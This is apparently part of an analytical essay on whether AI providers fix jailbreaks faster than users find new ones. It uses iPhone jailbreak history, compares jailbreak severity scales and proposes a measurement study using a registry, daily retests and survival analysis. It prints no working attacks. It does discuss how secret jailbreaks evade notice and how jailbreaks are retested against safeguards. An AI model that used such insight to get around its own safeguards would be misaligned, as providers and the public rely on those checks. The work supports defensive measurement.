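People who jailbreak an iPhone remove Apple's limits on what software it can run. Apple fixes the flaws they use, and they look for others. In the early years, a new jailbreak almost always appeared shortly after Apple's autumn update, according to iDownloadBlog's *Why iPhone jailbreaks aren’t released as frequently as they once were*. Users waited 326 days for a jailbreak of iOS 26. Within iOS 26, the tool supported only versions 26.0 and 26.0.1 on devices with A12 or A13 chips, as MacRumors' *iOS 26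 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reported.

iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) attributes the scarcity to Apple's work on the core of the operating system and the code that starts the phone. This is the best precedent for the view that fixes can last. A large and enthusiastic community had working jailbreaks for years, and the company still managed to stretch the wait to most of a year.

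But Apple's defences may not be the only reason iPhone jailbreaking declined, because people also lost interest. Google searches for it peaked in 2012, according to *Ode to Gaolbreaking* (2026), a post on the personal website vale.rocks, and Apple later built in many of the features people had wanted. AI providers can only partly copy Apple's approach. A security researcher with approved access to a model's hacking abilities has less reason to look for a jailbreak, but no provider can offer that access to a criminal.

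Public releases also exclude the jailbreaks that people keep secret. iVerify, a phone security company, says that breaking into iPhones became so complex that the work moved from the public community to commercial firms, which guarded their techniques. The wait for a public jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of what a government with a large budget can buy. If the same happens with language models, hobbyists will find fewer jailbreaks and providers will get less early warning, while the best-funded attackers will continue to break the models.

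The checkm8 iPhone jailbreak resembles the problem with open-weight models because it used a flaw in permanent start-up code, which Apple couldn't change on devices it had already sold. The jailbreak remained useful until those devices grew old. The last of them, the seventh-generation iPad, couldn't run iPadOS 26, as iDownloadBlog's *iPadOS 26 drops support for iPad (7th generation)* reported. Downloaded language models will also become outdated, but one that can help with a weapon today will still be able to in ten years.

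Providers of hosted models can observe attempts more easily than Apple can, because users have to experiment on the provider's servers, whereas iPhone owners can experiment on their own devices for months without Apple seeing any attempts. But Apple can close a flaw without making the phone less useful to most people, and it can design new chips to protect the software. A language model has to accept almost any text and give a helpful answer to most of it, so its provider has much less room to tighten the rules.

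Even a long wait for a new jailbreak doesn't prove that there won't be another. Before iOS 26 arrived, iDownloadBlog published an opinion piece titled *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*. The new jailbreak came out the following August.

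## What evidence would settle the question

To compare properly how fast providers and users adapt, we would need three dates for each of a large number of jailbreaks: when someone first used it, when the provider blocked it, and when users had a replacement. No public dataset seems to give all three. Shen and colleagues tested old prompts on only three versions of GPT-3.5, and Gasmi and colleagues left their planned retests for later.

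Researchers have had this kind of data on ordinary software flaws for years. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Frei and colleagues that dated the discovery, disclosure, exploitation and repair of 14,000 vulnerabilities published between 1996 and 2006. Within a month of disclosure, 95% of the exploits were available, compared with 55% to 85% of the patches. Nobody can yet put jailbreaks and providers' fixes on one timeline like this.

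Some public projects have come close. Scale AI, a company that tests language models, ranked them by how many of 1,000 fixed prompts drew a harmful answer. Rerunning those prompts regularly could have shown how quickly each provider dealt with them, but Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists the test as deprecated since January 2025. The industry consortium MLCommons removed system names from the results of its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so outsiders can't follow any one provider. In a later plan, MLCommons (2026) promises attacks that others can reproduce and categories stable enough for comparisons over time. That would help, though a test run once or twice a year can't date a fix to within a few days.

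AI companies may privately hold some of the missing data. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the Forum's member companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement, though the update gives no counts or dates. If each company also recorded when its own models stopped answering those prompts, the Forum could calculate how long several providers took to fix them.

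Forecasting sites don't seem to have a question on which side adapts faster. The nearest is on Manifold, where people bet play money. Pressman's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024) asked whether this would happen by the end of 2024, and the market put the chance at 4%. Pressman would have settled it by judging whether three respected experts had said so. Another question, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, uses the security of programs such as Linux and Chrome as its standard. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about epidemics. The median expert thought that several hypothetical advances in language models would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. None of these forecasts concerns speed, probably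 in part because a question about speed would need a published figure to settle it, and few such figures are published.

### Biases in the existing evidence

Secret jailbreaks are missing from every public count, and they probably last longer than the rest because nobody reports them, so the public record makes providers look faster than they are. If a provider fixes 90 public jailbreaks in 3 days each, while 10 secret ones work for 100 days each, the average time to fix (F) is 3 days in the public record but 12.7 days overall. Secrecy also makes providers look faster by making the time to next jailbreak (N) seem longer than it is, since someone may have had the replacement all along.

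Bounty agreements keep the public from learning about both successful jailbreaks and any quick repairs. OpenAI's confidentiality terms, quoted by AI Frontiers, cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's are similarly strict. Jailbreaks reported through a bounty are likely to be fixed quickly, because the finder tells the provider directly. It is hard to know whether leaving these cases out of the public record makes providers or users look faster.

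Most of what we know about fixes comes from the companies that made them. These companies decide which cases to publish, and a fix that took one business day makes a better announcement than one that took three months. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, which is one reason Gray Swan set up its tracker.

Claims made at launch are biased in the users' favour. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read blog Schneier on Security, repeated the claim in its title without rating the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported in that period as minor. The starting time can also be wrong. A commenter on Pressman's question wrote that someone credited with breaking Gray Swan's Cygnet model within 24 hours of release had in fact had early access for weeks. Nobody in the discussion proved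 this, but a claim of "within 24 hours" is weak evidence of speed unless we know when the work began.

These biases skew the evidence in different directions, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out. Collecting more anecdotes of the same kind won't remove them.

### Weighting jailbreaks by severity

A count of jailbreaks is of little use if it gives the same weight to one that makes a chatbot swear and one that makes it write ransomware. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four scores:

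- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak led the model to a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level.

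The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It too has four components, each scored from 0 to 3, and it combines them into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each component:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
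| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. Capability gain also limits how low or high the final rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

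Both scales are designed to help companies decide what to fix first, so researchers would have to adapt them to study speed. One difficulty is that both measure capability gain against whatever other tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would be severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to judge present danger, but researchers should also keep each jailbreak's original score so that they don't mistake a falling score for a fix.

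Ease of discovery causes a different problem, because a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret scores low on this factor. The overall rating will therefore tend to be too low for jailbreaks that the public record already misses. To measure adaptation speed, it would be better to group jailbreaks by capability gain and scope, and to record separately how easy they are to find and use.

It is also unclear how much more a severe jailbreak should count in an average fix time. Anthropic says only that each level is several times more serious than the one below. Suppose a provider fixes 20 jailbreaks at level 1 in a day each and one at level 4 in 30 days. The plain average is 2.4 days. The weighted average is about 23 days if each level counts four times as much as the one below, and about 9 days if it counts twice as much. Since nobody knows the right factor, publishing a separate time for each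 level would be safer.

The most common objection is that providers wrote both scales. Anthropic drafted its own with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the Forum's founders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Any provider that wants to play down a jailbreak can use the rule to argue that other models already do the same thing. Anthropic made that argument about Fable 5 and seems to have been right. The ban on lowering the final level is a weak protection if the provider also chooses the scores that go into it.

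Outsiders have interests as well. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a scale from a company that pays for jailbreaks and sells protection against them. It combines the share of vendors affected (V), the share of models affected (M), the share of subjects to which a user can adapt the jailbreak (R), and the average fidelity of the answers (D):

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3D).

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't measure what the attacker gains over existing tools, so the same jailbreak could score zero on the providers' scales. This may be reasonable, because a jailbreak that works everywhere reveals a common weakness even if the answers it produces today are harmless.

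Microsoft takes a third approach. According to Kumari, it thinks an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than on the technique. Consequences are the best measure of harm, but they are usually known too late to help decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak. An independent panel could score each jailbreak on both kinds of scale without knowing whose model it came from. If providers' own scores were consistently lower than the panel's, we would know roughly how much to correct them. Biology and chemistry would need separate scales, since both providers' scales cover only cyber.

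### A study that could answer the question

The study would begin with a registry of misuse prompts. Each entry would record the model version, a severity score, and the dates of the earliest known use, the report to the provider, the fix and the first working replacement prompt. The public would see the dates and severity scores but not the prompts.

Parts of this already exist. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for standard reports, shared infrastructure and protection for outside researchers. The reporting tool *FLARE-AI* (2026), which followed an audit of 12 existing reporting systems and comments from 49 experts, turns one submission into a standard, machine-readable report and can send it to several developers and registries at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say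 that it is still a demo and delivers reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes plans to feed these reports into CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes for software flaws and could then give AI flaws the same kind of public identifiers. AI Frontiers has called for a clearinghouse of this sort to publish, for each model, how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

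A registry could also record some secret jailbreaks. Someone who finds one could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the prompt that doesn't reveal it. If they published the prompt a year later, anyone could check that they had it on the earlier date. Criminals wouldn't take part, but hobbyists and researchers might, at least for the credit. Providers could add any earlier uses they find in their logs.

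An independent body, perhaps a government institute such as AISI, would then rerun a fixed set of jailbreaks every day on the live services. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) mentions a possible starting point, a minimum standard that defines attacks every leading model should withstand. The testers would need many attempts a day because models don't always give the same answer. If a jailbreak works half the time and they try it once a day, it will fail three days in a row 12.5% of the time, and they may wrongly record a fix. With 20 attempts a day, the chance that all of them fail on a given day is about one in a million. The testers would also send harmless requests on the same topics to see whether the provider had simply started refusing more.

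The body would keep the prompts in locked storage, score the answers with software, delete the dangerous ones and publish only dates and rates. It would need the provider's legal permission, but its accounts should look like anyone else's so that the provider can't treat them differently. Daily testing might still reveal the jailbreaks to the provider and so shorten F. The testers could check for this by running half the prompts daily and the rest monthly. If the provider blocked the daily half much sooner, the testing would probably be the cause.

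A fixed set also becomes outdated. It can show how long known jailbreaks last but not how quickly people invent new ones. To measure that, the study would give experts the same amount of time to attack every major release, say 200 hours, with the same access and the same standard for success. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a partial precedent because it tested four models with the same attacks under the same conditions. After each fix, the testers would continue until they found a replacement, which would measure N.

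Testers also improve. Davies says that attackers grow more sophisticated as defences get better, so the same number of hours produces a stronger attack each year. The study could correct for this by asking providers to keep an older model running with its safeguards unchanged. Suppose the old model took 50 hours to break last year and takes 20 now, while the new one takes 100. The time needed to break the newest model has doubled since last year, but today's testers need five times as long to break the new model as the old one.

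The last part would measure how providers respond to reports. Researchers would find new jailbreaks and randomly assign them to three groups. They would report some through the public form under an unknown name, report others through a well-known organisation's contacts, and leave a few unreported for 30 days, using each regularly to see whether the provider noticed it without a report. Only low-severity jailbreaks could go in the unreported group, since it would be wrong to leave a dangerous one open just to measure the response. The results for that group might therefore make providers look slower than they are with serious jailbreaks.

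### Counting the jailbreaks that nobody has fixed

Some jailbreaks will still work when such a study ends. The time needed to fix them is unknown, but it must be longer than the time they have already lasted. Statisticians call such records censored, and survival analysis is the standard way to use them. Doctors use it to study how long patients live, and Przymus and colleagues used it to study how long software vulnerabilities last.

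In a hypothetical study, testers track ten jailbreaks for 30 days. The provider fixes six, on days 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 14. The testers can no longer test another after day 10, when the provider retires the model it targets. The other three still work at the end.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of jailbreaks that still work after t days. For each day with a fix, it works out the share of jailbreaks that survive the day, which is 1 minus the number of fixes (d) divided by the number of jailbreaks still under observation just before (n). It then multiplies these shares together:

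S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all days with a fix up to t.

| Day | What happens | Under observation just before | Multiply by | Estimated share still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 fix | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 fixes | 9 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 5 | 1 fix | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 8 | 1 fix | 6 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 lost | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 14 | 1 fix | 4 | 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 30 | Study ends with 3 still working | 3 | 1 | 37.5% |

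The jailbreak lost on day 10 counts as under observation only until then, so the fix on day 14 is one out of four rather than one out of five. The median time to fix is day 8, the first day on which the estimated share of jailbreaks still unfixed is 50% or below.

A provider that reported only its completed fixes would appear much faster, because the jailbreaks that take longest to fix are the most likely to be unfixed when the study ends. The six completed fixes took a median of 4 days, half the Kaplan–Meier figure, and an average of 5.8 days. In an extreme case, a provider could fix one easy jailbreak in a day, ignore nine others and report an average of one day.

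The difference can change the answer to the whole question. In the simple model, a model is open to jailbreaks for F / (F + N) of the time, and F is an average, so the median won't do. The area under the Kaplan–Meier curve gives the average number of days that a jailbreak works within the 30-day study:

2 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.375 = 15.1 days.

The true average is higher still, because three jailbreaks were working when the study stopped. The same data give an F of either 5.8 or 15.1 days. If N is 10 days, the first value means that the model is open 37% of the time and the provider is ahead, while the second means that it is open 60% of the time and users are ahead.

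Ten jailbreaks are far too few to support a conclusion. A standard 95% confidence interval for the median in this example runs from 3 days to beyond the end of the study. The method also assumes that the jailbreak lost on day 10 was as likely to be fixed as those that remained. If providers tend to retire models whose jailbreaks are hardest to fix, the estimate will be too short. The method also can't correct for secret jailbreaks that never enter the registry.

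Przymus and colleagues' results show how much these choices matter. They found a median of 34 days to fix a software vulnerability, with 20% still unfixed after 150 days. But to reduce noise, they kept only cases that ended within a year, about 62,800 out of 97,700. If all the others were real fixes that took longer than a year, the median for the whole set would be just under 150 days. Some of the others were probably late mentions of an old vulnerability rather than late fixes, so the true median may lie between the two. The study also missed repairs that developers made without naming the vulnerability. Rerunning jailbreak prompts daily would avoid this problem, because testers would see a prompt stop working whether or not the provider announced a fix.

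The same method works for N and for the hours it takes to break a new model. If the testers spend their 200 hours without breaking the model, its time counts as longer than 200 hours in the calculation.

### Results that would support or refute each position

These tests need thresholds, ideally agreed on before anyone sees the data. The ones below are reasonable but not the only options. They apply to jailbreaks of at least medium severity on hosted models, because it is already clear that users can quickly get a chatbot to do milder things, such as swear.

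The claim that users adapt faster would be well supported if most leading models were open more than half the time and replacement jailbreaks usually appeared before the provider had finished the previous fix. The support would be stronger if the fingerprints in the registry later showed that finders often held several spare jailbreaks. If N were typically at least ten times F and few spares came to light, the claim would be wrong about the present. It could still be right about the trend if N were shrinking relative to F from one release to the next, so the study would have to run for at least two or three years.

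Providers would be ahead if their models were open to jailbreaks, including unreported ones, less than about a tenth of the time, while harmless requests got through about as often as before. The hours experts need to jailbreak each new release would also have to rise, after correcting for improvements in testers' skill. The claim would fail if providers fixed reported jailbreaks in days but left unreported ones working for months, because their speed would then depend on other people reporting jailbreaks. It would also fail if false refusals rose sharply with every fix, or if testers kept finding new jailbreaks within hours of a fix.

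The claim that there is no single race is the easiest to support, because results will always differ somewhat between providers and between kinds of harm. A fair test should require the leader to differ, not only the size of the lead. Four providers and three kinds of harm give twelve combinations. If users were clearly ahead in five and providers in seven, and most combinations kept the same leader the following year, a single answer would be misleading. If the same side led in eleven or twelve, the claim would be refuted for hosted models, however much the margins varied. About 30 jailbreaks per combination, or 360 in all, would give usable estimates.

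Supporters of this view also think that investment determines who is ahead. The study could test that by comparing expert hours at one provider before and after it adds a classifier for one kind of harm, with a provider that adds nothing as a control. If expert hours rose only where the new classifier applied, investment would be the likely explanation. If they rose about equally at both providers, the cause would have to be something else, such as a general improvement in how models recognise harmful requests.
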